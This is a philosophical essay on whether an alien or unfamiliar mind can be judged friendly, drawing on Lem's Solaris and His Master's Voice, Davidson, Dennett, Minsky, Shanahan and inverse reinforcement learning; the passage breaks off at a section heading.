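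Sartorius prefers the idea that the ocean copies people without understanding them. He is sure it has no notion of what an individual is, or of how shocking the crew find their situation. The dress that cannot be undone fits this well, because a copyist working from someone's memory of a dress might not know that people take dresses off. Kelvin believes the ocean chooses whom to copy by finding the most durable traces in memory. If so, the cruelty could be accidental, because people tend not to forget what they are most ashamed of. A crew member whose most durable memory was happy would provide a test, since he would get a welcome visitor if the ocean selected for durability but not if it selected for pain. But there are only four cases, and the reader never learns who visits Snaut and Sartorius.

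Near the end, Kelvin proposes that the ocean might be an imperfect god. Shmoop's *Solaris Chapter 14 Summary* describes this god as wanting to free itself from matter but being unable to. Snaut suggests, not very seriously, that it may be a child at play. Evidence for Kelvin's idea would have to show that the ocean tried to do something and failed. Its structures do crack and sink back into the jelly, but nobody can say whether a collapsed symmetriad is a failed attempt or a finished work, so almost anything the ocean did would fit the idea.

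Most of these explanations run into the same difficulty, because what the visitors reveal about the ocean's motives depends on what the ocean knows. Sending Harey back might be generous if the ocean thinks she disappeared by accident. It would be cruel if the ocean knows that she terrifies Kelvin, and neither generous nor cruel if the ocean does not know that Kelvin exists.

### Critics and mirrors

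Snaut thinks the trouble lies with the people. He tells Kelvin that humans claim to want contact with other civilisations but really want to extend the Earth's borders and find a flattering picture of themselves. "We have no need of other worlds," he says. "We need mirrors." The visitors also show the crew members themselves, in a way they cannot bear to see.

Several critics have built on this speech. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay argued in 1985 that every strategy for understanding the ocean projects human qualities onto it. Others, including Ann Weinstone in her 1994 essay "Resisting Monsters", have connected the novel with colonialism. *Solaris Is About a Black Woman*, published in The Stranger, bases a similar argument on Gibarian's visitor, a huge, silent Black woman in a straw skirt. It rejects the suggestion that she is there only to frighten white readers and argues that the novel is about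 the science of colonialism.

These readings explain a good deal about the scientists, but they don't establish the ocean's attitude. People project onto things that have minds as well as things that don't. Percival Lowell saw irrigation works on Mars where there was nothing, and a jealous husband can project onto a wife who has thoughts of her own. Projection is therefore a reason to distrust human reports that the ocean is kind, cruel or empty, and it applies equally to all three.

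Rieger (2022), in *The "alien" alien in Stanislaw Lem's Solaris*, reads the ocean as an intelligence that nobody can know. He cites Grattenstrom, a self-taught physicist whose booklet Kelvin remembers in the station's library. Grattenstrom argues that the human mind cannot understand anything non-human deeply enough to communicate with it. Rieger compares this with Kurt Gödel's mathematical proof that certain mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved. In Rieger's view, both men worked within a discipline and discovered its limits.

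Comparing Grattenstrom's booklet to Gödel's proof is generous to Grattenstrom, because Gödel lays out each step for anyone to check and Lem reports only the booklet's conclusions. Decades of failure also don't prove impossibility, particularly when the researchers have a single specimen that never does the same thing twice. Rieger adds that the planet understands a great deal about the researchers, since it can replicate people from their memories. If Sartorius is right, it may understand nothing about them, because it could copy their memories without understanding them, as a photocopier copies a love letter.

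Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode go further than Rieger in one respect. They think that even calling the ocean "unknowable" claims too much, because it implies that we have at least managed to describe it. In their view, Kelvin meets the ocean through his body instead. He feels watched in an empty room, his skin prickles, and he bites his fist until it bleeds to convince himself that he is real. At the end he stares at the waves and feels "as if" he were "forgiving it for everything".

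This may be a good description of what happens to Kelvin, but it cannot show what the ocean is like. His skin would prickle in the same way if the ocean were mindless, since people can feel watched even when they are alone. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode do not claim otherwise. They doubt that contact in the ordinary sense takes place even in the last scene, and they describe the presence Kelvin discovers as "empty".

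### Whether the ocean is friendly

The five senses of "friendly" give different results for the ocean. Beneficial effect can at least be discussed, and the ocean's record is poor. Doubinsky states that it has never directly killed anyone, which is fair in the case of Gibarian, who took his own life. But Kelvin calls the lost explorer Fechner "the ocean's first victim". The benefits are a steady orbit, which suits the station well, and Kelvin's second chance with Harey, which he comes to value before losing her again.

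The crew don't have enough evidence to conclude that the ocean will reliably benefit them. To expect good treatment in new situations, they would need to see some pattern in how it has treated them so far. The only benefit they can count on is the planet's steady orbit, which the ocean was maintaining long before they arrived. They have no idea how it will respond to another beam.

Goodwill is harder to judge. The ocean can evidently use what is in people's memories, but nobody knows whether it represents people as beings whose lives can go well or badly. Shared values would require it to rank outcomes, and nobody has identified any preference of its other than keeping clear of the red sun. The crew can rule out only mutual friendship, because that would require them to know of the ocean's goodwill, and they know of none even if the ocean adores them.

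For goodwill and shared values, the failure could mean either that the ocean has an attitude towards humans that we cannot find out, or that it has no attitude of the kind we are asking about. On the first reading, the weight *w* that the ocean gives to human well-being has a value that nobody can learn, while on the second there is no *w*. Having no *w* is different from indifference, because an indifferent mind still ranks outcomes but leaves humans out of the ranking. If the ocean does not rank outcomes at all, "It bears us no goodwill" is true of it as it is true of a waterfall, and it would be a mistake to read the sentence as an accusation.

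If the ocean has a hidden attitude toward the crew, it makes sense for them to keep looking for it and to worry about causing offence. If it has none, they should stop trying to appease the ocean and study it as they would dangerous weather. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that every mind must be interpretable, which would support the view that the ocean has no attitude if it really is beyond all interpretation.

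Lem's own remarks support different readings of the ocean. In an interview about Andrei Tarkovsky's film of the novel, reproduced on Lem.pl, he linked Harey's returns to Immanuel Kant's "thing-in-itself", meaning reality apart from how it appears to us. He called it "the Other Side which cannot be penetrated", which suggests that something is there but we can't reach it. But in "The Solaris Station", an essay of December 2002 on Lem.pl, he warned against calling the ocean either "thinking" or "non-thinking", while insisting that it was active and did some things voluntarily. If "thinking" is the wrong sort of word for the ocean, "friendly" probably is too.

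In the essay, Lem also writes that he wanted to portray a human encounter with something that certainly exists but "cannot be reduced to human concepts, ideas or images". He was annoyed when people described the story as a romance, and pointed out that he had not called the book *Love in Outer Space*.

### A kind message in His Master's Voice

A character in Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968) reaches a friendlier verdict. Peter Hogarth, a mathematician, joins a secret American project in the Nevada desert to decode a stream of neutrinos from space. According to Kirkus Reviews, Hogarth shows that the stream is a message, probably meant for civilisations far more advanced than ours. From a small fragment, the scientists make "Frog Eggs", a jelly that lives on nuclear reactions. They never learn what the message means, but Hogarth becomes convinced that its senders are benevolent.

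Hogarth's main evidence is that the emission appears to encourage the chemistry from which life begins, and that "Frog Eggs" turns out to be useless as a weapon. According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, he clings to the theory that a kindly civilisation sent a "life signal", though neither he nor the reader has great confidence in it.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to test his inference. An observation *E* multiplies the odds that the senders are benevolent by the ratio P(*E* | benevolent) / P(*E* | not benevolent). *E* is strong evidence of benevolence only if benevolent senders would be much more likely than other senders to produce it.

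The harmlessness of "Frog Eggs" is weak evidence that the senders were benevolent. Suppose that 95% of fragments from benevolent senders would be useless as weapons. Most things are useless as weapons, so the figure for indifferent senders might be 90%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and Hogarth's odds hardly change. His colleagues have decoded very little of the message, and the rest may be more dangerous. The ratio would be much larger if he could show that the senders had deliberately made the dangerous uses impossible, but to show this he would have to know what else the message could have contained.

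The message's encouragement of life is better evidence of goodwill, because it is a rather specific effect and it is not obvious why an indifferent sender would produce it. It could still be a by-product of the kind of beam that carries well over long distances. There may also be no sender, since the scientists cannot entirely exclude a natural process. Even someone who encourages life on purpose need not care about any particular living thing; a farmer, for example, sows a field with great care and then harvests it. At best, Hogarth has some evidence that the senders favour life in general. That is much weaker than evidence of goodwill towards humans, who did not exist when the message was sent if it is as old as he thinks.

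Hogarth is still in a better position than Kelvin to ask about intentions. A message is normally meant for somebody, so if the signal he studies is a message, he can reasonably ask what its senders wanted the recipients to have. But nobody has shown that the visitors on Solaris are meant for anyone.

### What a novel can show

*Solaris* makes it easy to imagine people living beside something powerful and active for decades, studying it competently, and still being unable to tell whether it is friendly. This is enough to show that patience and good instruments need not produce an answer. The novel gives weaker support to the idea that a mind could have no attitudes we would recognise, because a story can seem coherent while hiding a contradiction, as many time-travel plots do, and Lem never describes such a mind from the inside.

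A story also differs from a real investigation in that there may be nothing left to find. Lem recalled, in a comment on Lem.pl, that when he wrote the scene in which a drunken Snaut cowers from Kelvin, he had no idea what Snaut was afraid of and found out by continuing to write. He never wrote down what the ocean wanted, so further reading can't settle whether it has a hidden attitude. A real ocean would presumably either have one or not, even if nobody ever discovered which.

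The novel also cannot show that such a case is likely. The instruments fail and the signals never repeat because Lem chose to write them that way, and he could as easily have let the mathematicians succeed. Weissert (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem and a Topology of Mind*, finds contact failing throughout Lem's fiction, from a fairly harmless lack of a common language in *The Invincible* to genocide in *Fiasco*. These failures reflect what Lem found worth writing about, so they are poor evidence of how often contact with a real alien mind would fail.

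## Whether a mind can be too strange to interpret

Davidson claimed that every mind must be interpretable, a conclusion he reached by considering how anyone could come to understand a completely unknown language. If the claim is true, it counts against the idea that the ocean in *Solaris* has an attitude nobody can discover.

### Translating from nothing

Davidson's mentor W. V. Quine had already posed the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who meets people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. She has no dictionary or interpreter, so she can only watch what the speakers do and what happens around them. Quine called her task radical translation. When a rabbit runs past, one of the speakers says "Gavagai!" In his place she would have said "Lo, a rabbit!", so she writes that down as a tentative translation to test the next time a rabbit appears.

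Seeing more rabbits will not tell the linguist exactly what "gavagai" refers to, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she has to decide which of the speaker's words means "same". A different decision would support a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers ever do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Davidson agreed that there could be such rivals but found them less troubling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures.

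This kind of indeterminacy would not much worry the settlers whose air an unknown intelligence has cleaned, because two readings that fit everything the intelligence could ever do would predict the same treatment of the settlers. The readings might still differ on whether it has goodwill. One might be that it wants to help people, and the other that it wants clean air, a wish that happens always to lead to the same actions.

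### The principle of charity

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson changed the linguist's task slightly. Instead of matching foreign sentences with her own, she states the conditions under which the foreign sentences are true:

"Gavagai!" is true when speaker *x* says it at time *t* if and only if a rabbit is visible to *x* at *t*.

A full theory of the language would yield a statement like this for every sentence. Such a theory is hard to build because what a speaker says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the linguist knows neither. If the speaker thinks small brown animals are ghosts, "gavagai" might mean "ghost".

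Davidson's solution was to hold the beliefs constant while working out the meanings. The linguist assumes that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in his position, and that his beliefs mostly fit together logically. Philosophers call these two assumptions the principle of charity. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) illustrates it with ketches and yawls, two types of sailing boat that differ in the position of a mast. A ketch sails by, and a friend with good eyesight and a clear view admires the "yawl". He is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to have misjudged where the mast is.

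Davidson's principle of charity is a requirement for interpretation and has little to do with kindness. "Charity is forced on us," he writes, because an interpreter who assumed that most of a speaker's beliefs were false would have nothing to connect his words to. She can still conclude that he is wrong about particular things, especially if she can explain the mistake by poor light or bad teaching.

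### The argument against wholly alien concepts

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that a mind uses to sort its world. Davidson asked whether one could be completely foreign to ours. He first tied schemes to languages, so that two minds have different schemes only if neither's language can be translated into the other's. He then looked for evidence that could show both that some activity was a language and that nobody could translate it.

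Davidson thought that untranslatable activity is not language, but he argued for this rather than assuming it by definition. His argument relies on the connection between speech and thought. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must present himself as believing it, and must intend to do so. It is hard to see how anyone could attribute such complex attitudes to him without being able to translate his words.

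Davidson considered two other marks that might let us recognise a language. The first is that a language organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and a person told to organise the closet but not its contents would not know what to do. A language likewise has to sort particular things, and we could tell that it did so only if we could pick out the same things ourselves. The second is that a language fits experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so a wholly alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

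Davidson's last premise is that we cannot understand truth, as applied to language, apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for German must imply sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson thought that if we could not translate an alien's sentences, we would not know what we meant by calling them largely true.

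Partial failure of translation makes more sense than total failure, because we can recognize it against a background of successful translation. Even then, no evidence can force us to say that the speakers have different concepts rather than different opinions. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. He also declined to say that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, since he thought that claim made no more sense than its opposite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, an interpreter who can't make sense of a creature's sounds has no grounds for giving them meaning and no evidence that the creature is a rational agent.

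If Davidson is right, the word "friendly" is meaningful when applied to any mind that has goals. Such a mind must have many beliefs about our world that we would count as true, and it must act on them in ways that make some sense. We could then ask whether it wants human well-being. The weight *w* that it gives to our well-being would have a value, possibly zero, so calling the mind friendly would be meaningful even if it was false. Davidson could answer the apparent counterexample of the ocean by saying that Kelvin's colleagues have no grounds for calling it a mind until they can interpret it.

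The argument is about speakers, however, and the settlers' intelligence has never said anything. Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs, and he accepted that this rules out dogs. Most people who have watched a dog wait for its owner will doubt this conclusion more than any of his premises.

### Objections to Davidson

Davidson's claim about truth and translation is open to doubt. In 1900, archaeologists on Crete found clay tablets in a script called Linear B, which nobody could read until the 1950s. Before then, scholars did not doubt that the marks were writing, or that much of what they recorded was true. Davidson could answer that the scholars knew the writers were human and expected, correctly, that a translation was possible. So the tablets show only that people can recognise a language before they can translate it, and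 he needs the stronger claim that nobody could recognise a language that was permanently untranslatable.

Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian into English. He argues that if a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him. That doubt might be reasonable at a first meeting, but if we had traded with Saturnians for a century and followed their medical advice, it would be odd to doubt our translations only when they mentioned Pluto. Their testimony would be some reason to think that Plutonians had minds, even though we could not interpret them ourselves.

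Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists is not limited to what we can understand. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can speak and look after themselves, but they will never understand general relativity. If there were nobody else in the world, one of them might still suspect that reality had features he could not understand. He would be right, and Davidson's argument would give his friends no good reason to dismiss the suspicion. Nagel thought we might be in the same position.

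This is a strong objection to any argument that something is false because we could never have grounds to say it. It is weaker support for the claim that a wholly alien mind is possible, because Nagel's nine-year-olds would understand much of what other adults said to them, such as remarks about food, pain and the weather. But even a partial failure to understand could make a judgement about friendliness wrong. A four-year-old knows what a needle is and what "hold still" means, but if she has no idea what measles is, she sees a vaccination only as two adults pinning her down and hurting her.

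Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On a common reading, words get their meaning from the activities they are used in, and a lion's life is too unlike ours for its words to mean much to us. The remark seems wrong about lions, whose interest in meat, shade and cubs is easy to understand, but it would be more plausible about a mind that did not eat, age or raise young.

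Charity also gives an interpreter much more agreement about facts than about what matters. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012), a blog post about understanding extraterrestrials, gives an example from Orson Scott Card's *Ender* novels. Humans go to war with a hive species for which the death of one member is about as serious as the loss of a hair. Both species can recognise that an individual has died, but only humans consider a single death a disaster.

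In "Expressing Evaluations", a lecture published in 1984, Davidson argued that an interpreter must find a speaker's basic values largely like her own, for the same reason that she must find his beliefs largely true. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer makes this hard to accept. To understand it, an observer needs to know what paperclips are and assume that it pursues them sensibly, but she doesn't need to want paperclips herself. So even if we could interpret every mind, some might care about nothing that we care about.

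### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a weaker test that does not require speech. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) quotes his description of it as treating something "as if it were a rational agent". In Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and goals if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

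Predictions based on something's beliefs and desires have to improve on simpler ones. Dennett joked that a lectern could be seen as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we could already predict that from knowing it is furniture.

A thermostat can barely be interpreted as wanting anything. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour until someone holds a candle under the sensor and the heating goes off in a cold room. "It wants the sensor at 20 degrees" and "It wants its metal strip in a certain position" both account for that case. The thermostat's behaviour doesn't favour either of these two, and the wiring diagram predicts as much as they do. Goodwill is easier to rule out, because supposing that the thermostat cares about the people in the house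 adds no predictions.

An ant colony that sends out more foragers when food is plentiful, or moves to a drier nest, behaves as if it wanted food and shelter, although no single ant has a plan. But army ants that lose their trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. This would surprise someone who assumed the colony wanted to survive, but someone who knew the rule each ant follows could have predicted it. Interpreting the colony as if it had goals therefore leaves it unclear whether it has a goal that it sometimes fails to reach, or only the ants' habits, which usually benefit it.

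It is hard to make sense of an octopus without the stance. Shanahan cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who watched octopuses for ten years and had "no real doubt" that they experience their lives. Godfrey-Smith's evidence includes their attention to new things and their habit of throwing objects at one another. An octopus that throws a shell at its neighbour might be trying to hurt it, drive it off, or just clear out its own den. Observers could distinguish some of these motives by checking whether the octopus aims and whether it stops once the neighbour leaves. It would be harder to tell whether it bears the neighbour any ill will. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Shanahan also quotes, denies that octopuses regard each other as selves. If he is right, an octopus can want its neighbour gone without wanting the neighbour's life to go badly.

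Dennett thought that if two descriptions of a mind would always predict its behavior equally well, no deeper fact decided between them. Such cases are rarer than they look, because only a mind with goodwill, not a merely self-interested one, would keep helping people who had stopped being useful to it. There are formal limits on how far anyone can infer goals from actions, but the settlers' problem is only that a situation that would reveal the difference has not come up.

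### What scarcity might teach every mind

Interpreting an alien would be easier if the world pushed all intelligent minds towards the same ideas. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave two reasons to expect this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), though he admitted that his arguments were "very weak".

Minsky's first reason was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs a notion of things to manage what fills space and a notion of goals to manage its time. He argued that even aliens would have to divide scenes into objects rather than perceive them whole. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2^50) subsets of features, and a mind that did not group them would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

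Minsky's second reason, which he called sparseness, is that the simplest ideas have no close variants. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs, written as the rule sets that Alan Turing described in 1936. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. An evolving mind that tries simple processes first should therefore discover arithmetic early, and its arithmetic should be the same as ours. Nobody can change arithmetic only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, for example, 6 would have to be zero, and 4 plus 5 would be 3. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, which is a little unfair because they can track hours on a six-hour clock.

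What counts as simple may depend on a mind's machinery. Minsky expected two minds that use an idea in the same way to have built it in the same way, because each would try the simplest version first. But some small language models do clock arithmetic with trigonometry. They get the same answers as a child, using a method no child would find simple. Minsky noted that standing on two feet feels easy to us only because we have complicated equipment for it. He also conceded that his arguments might hold only for the early stages of a mind's development, when it still cares about surviving and controlling its surroundings, and that we might be unable to sympathise with what a far more advanced mind thought important.

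He wrote that storms and streams are not intelligent because they do not seem to solve the kinds of problem that need intelligence, and that there is no point in using the word if nobody can say how they resemble things that are intelligent. The physicist Stephen Wolfram disagrees. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he holds that swirling patterns on another planet can be as computationally sophisticated as anything on Earth, and so are examples of "alien intelligence". In that broad sense the ocean on Solaris and the weather are both intelligent, but nobody would infer from this that either has goals.

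Even if Minsky is right, he has shown only that aliens would have the concept of a goal, not which goals they would have. He expected humans and aliens to be able to converse "provided they are motivated to cooperate", and the settlers want to find out whether the aliens are. He thought it might be possible to discuss trade. Trade needs arithmetic and some idea of a bargain, but people trade with partners who do not care about them at all.

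### Content without a human measure

Davidson's interpreter asks what she would believe in the speaker's position, which makes her own mind the standard. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024; first published 2021), Cappelen and Dever try to credit AI systems with meaningful states without using human psychology as the standard. They start from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its connections to things outside the head. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because his use of the word is connected to the trees through other speakers.

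Cappelen and Dever discuss a program that labels a loan applicant "high risk". The program may rely on patterns in the data that no bank clerk would accept as reasons, but its label can still be about the risk of default because of how people developed the program and what they use it for. Existing externalist theories, including those that rely on charity, take human speakers as their model, so Cappelen and Dever rework these theories to remove features that non-humans need not have.

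If this succeeds, a mind could represent human well-being without thinking about it in any way we would recognise, which removes one obstacle to calling it friendly. But Mahant, in a review headed *Making AI Intelligible*, points out that the book builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to mean what the same words would mean from a human. The settlers have no such outputs, so they would have to find a state of the intelligence that changed whenever people fell ill and led it to clean the air. That would be good evidence that the state was about human health, but it would not show that the intelligence cared, since an electronic mousetrap also has a state that is about mice without caring about their welfare.

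Cappelen and Dever also consider systems whose goals change over time and allow that humans may be unable to interpret some of them. Pierucci and colleagues raise the related possibility that researchers could find a representation in a language model and manipulate it reliably without being able to explain its meaning in human terms.

### The void of inscrutability

Murray Shanahan's "Conscious Exotica" (2016) imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. It does nothing visible, but it gives off heat in a distinctive pattern. After long study, scientists discover that the heat comes from a computation, one part of which simulates a world while another controls a body in that world. Engineers then add a second body to the simulation for a human to operate. Shanahan calls this "engineering an encounter". It lets people study the creature as a diver might study an octopus,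 by following it, putting new objects in its way and seeing what it does, though it does not prove that the creature is conscious.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, also considers an entity that behaves in ways as complex as a whole human society, yet remains completely inscrutable. He rejects the idea that it might be conscious in some way we can never know about. Nagel made this idea famous in 1974 when he argued that there are facts about a bat's experience that no human language can express. Following Wittgenstein, Shanahan holds that words for consciousness get their meaning from what people can observe and share. If an entity's behaviour gives us no basis for using those words, they do not apply to it, and there is no hidden fact about whether it is conscious. On a chart of human-likeness against capacity for consciousness, the region for highly conscious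 and utterly unhuman minds is therefore empty, and Shanahan calls it the void of inscrutability.

Shanahan is writing about consciousness, but similar reasoning applies to goodwill. If nothing the ocean did could ever count for or against its caring about people, it is hard to say what it would mean to claim that it secretly cared. Nagel would say that the claim could still be true. Shanahan seems to be right, as long as "ever" is taken strictly. An intelligence's plan to remove the settlers' oxygen next century, for example, is not hidden in his sense, because it will become public when the oxygen runs out.

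In practice, scientists can report only that they have failed to interpret a mind so far, not that it can never be interpreted. Scholars took about fifty years to decipher the Linear B script. Shanahan expects a society to keep arguing about how to describe entities that people can meet, and to change its mind as it learns more. In 2022 the UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient, after a review of the evidence found with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria. The evidence came from studies of the animals' nervous systems and behaviour, without any reports from the octopuses themselves.

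## Inferring goals from behaviour

Even if the settlers' intelligence does have goals, and the settlers could watch everything it does, they might not be able to work them out. People routinely infer one another's goals from behaviour, and engineers have a method for doing the same, but both rely on assumptions that may be false of an unfamiliar mind.

### Working backwards from actions

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped it would help explain how people and animals learn, and supply rewards for training machines. Engineers have since used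 it for self-driving cars. A car that only copied a good driver's movements would fail on a new road, but one that had inferred what the driver cares about could apply it there.

Suppose a woman drives home every evening by a long road beside a lake. She may like the lake, or she may be avoiding a steep hill on the shorter road. An observer can wait until roadworks close the lake road and see whether she chooses another flat road or another road with a view of the water. Enough such observations will settle the question.

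Some ambiguity will remain, but it is mostly harmless. Her choices would stay the same if all her rewards were doubled, or if she gained a bonus on reaching the lake and gave it back on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour reveals an agent's rewards except for adjustments of roughly this second kind, but the theorem assumes that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible.

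### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Its planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

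The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further experiments on its behaviour would add nothing.

Even then, every possible reward function fits. For any *R*, a planner *p* that ignores the reward and always produces π gives *p*(*R*) = π. This planner is contrived, but scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a line through data, since infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points. They usually respond with Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation. The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't single out the true planner and reward.

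Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (*p*, *R*) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running *p* on *R* produces π, and that takes only one short instruction. So π cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. A few lines of code turn π into some very odd pairs. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. These pairs are hardly more complex than π, so by step 1 they are among the simplest that fit.
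3. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Whenever a pair fits, another pair with exactly the opposite reward also fits, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.
4. The pair that people would consider correct is probably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to separate what the agent wants from its mistakes. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of human shoppers would have to include details like this.

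The first three steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the correct answer was the shortest program in it. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly by pointing out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Even if the conjecture is false, step 3 still leaves the true reward roughly tied with its opposite. They also found that the measures of complexity they considered that count running time as well as length did not solve the problem.

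### A being that always feeds us

Suppose a being leaves food outside the settlers' town every morning, and would do so in any circumstances. Let *F* be a reward function that is 1 when people eat and −1 when they go hungry. At least three pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing actions fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | Why it leaves food | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes the action with the highest reward | *F* | It values people being fed, and succeeds | Friendly |
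| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −*F* | It values people starving, and fails every time | Hostile but completely inept |
| Reflex: leaves food whatever the reward | Zero | It has no reason | Neither |

All three predict breakfast tomorrow and every day after that, so the settlers might wonder why the difference matters. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two physical theories always give the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. But people want to know about preferences for reasons other than prediction. If the settlers thanked the being by giving it what it wants, they would eat well under the first verdict and starve themselves under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about this sort of ignorance. Whatever a helper does, under at least one reward function that fits the behaviour,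 the result falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst result anyone could produce.

The verdict would also matter if the being changed. An injury that happened to repair the perverse planner would end the deliveries.

The perverse planner may look like the competent one with its labels swapped. Engineers often write programs that minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward, and nobody calls those programs perverse. If nothing else in the being distinguishes wanting from avoiding, the first two rows of the table may describe the same mind in different notation. Dennett would probably agree. In a more complicated mind, the difference could be real. We might find a plan to starve the town, and something like disappointment whenever people ate.

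A hostile being could also feed people because it was misinformed. If it planned perfectly but believed that bread was poisonous to humans, it would leave bread at the gate. The settlers could expose it by convincing it that bread was harmless, but it might then find a way to actually harm them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) tries to establish which actions an AI might take when observers do not know its model of the world.

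### How people manage with each other

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observation alone. When a man searches all his pockets at his front door and then rings the bell, his neighbours infer that he has forgotten his keys, not that he wanted to be locked out. Davidson's principle of charity is another assumption of this kind.

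These assumptions usually work because the neighbours are built like the man at the door and also want to get into their houses. Neighbours rarely disagree, for example, about whether someone wants to starve. But the assumptions are not perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

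The settlers cannot assume even that much about the intelligence. They could imagine themselves in its place, but their conclusions would come from their own psychology, and they could not learn from the record of its behaviour that they were wrong.

### Evidence from other sources

The result covers only behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of evidence from inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a program, reading her code might show which explanation was right, because one version would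 calculate from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know what the variables stood for, and neither a brain nor the ocean in *Solaris* has labels on its parts.

A mind's origin is also evidence of its goals, though weaker evidence than it seems. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, so it favours those that eat, whatever they want. A creature that wanted to starve but always ate by mistake would leave as many descendants as one that wanted to eat. There is still good reason to doubt that such a creature would evolve, because it would need all the machinery for getting what it wanted, plus a fault that perfectly reversed the result. This doubt doesn't extend to creatures that eat by reflex, since evolution has produced many reflexes.

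Another option is to test a mind on tasks where its reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from such tasks how behaviour relates to reward, and using that to infer unknown rewards. This could work for a robot, or for a person researchers pay to pursue a particular goal. But the settlers do not know of any task where they could say what the intelligence was trying to achieve.

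Finally, observers can limit which planners they consider. Many researchers assume that agents are "noisily rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(*v*), where *v* is the action's value to the agent. Such an agent makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. This assumption excludes the perverse planner, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. Under it, someone who resolves every night to get up early but stays in bed every morning would seem not to want to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer human goals.

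It seems reasonable for the settlers to rule out a mind that is perfectly wrong about everything. But a more plausible danger is a competent mind that feeds people as a means to something else.

### A mind with a reason to behave well

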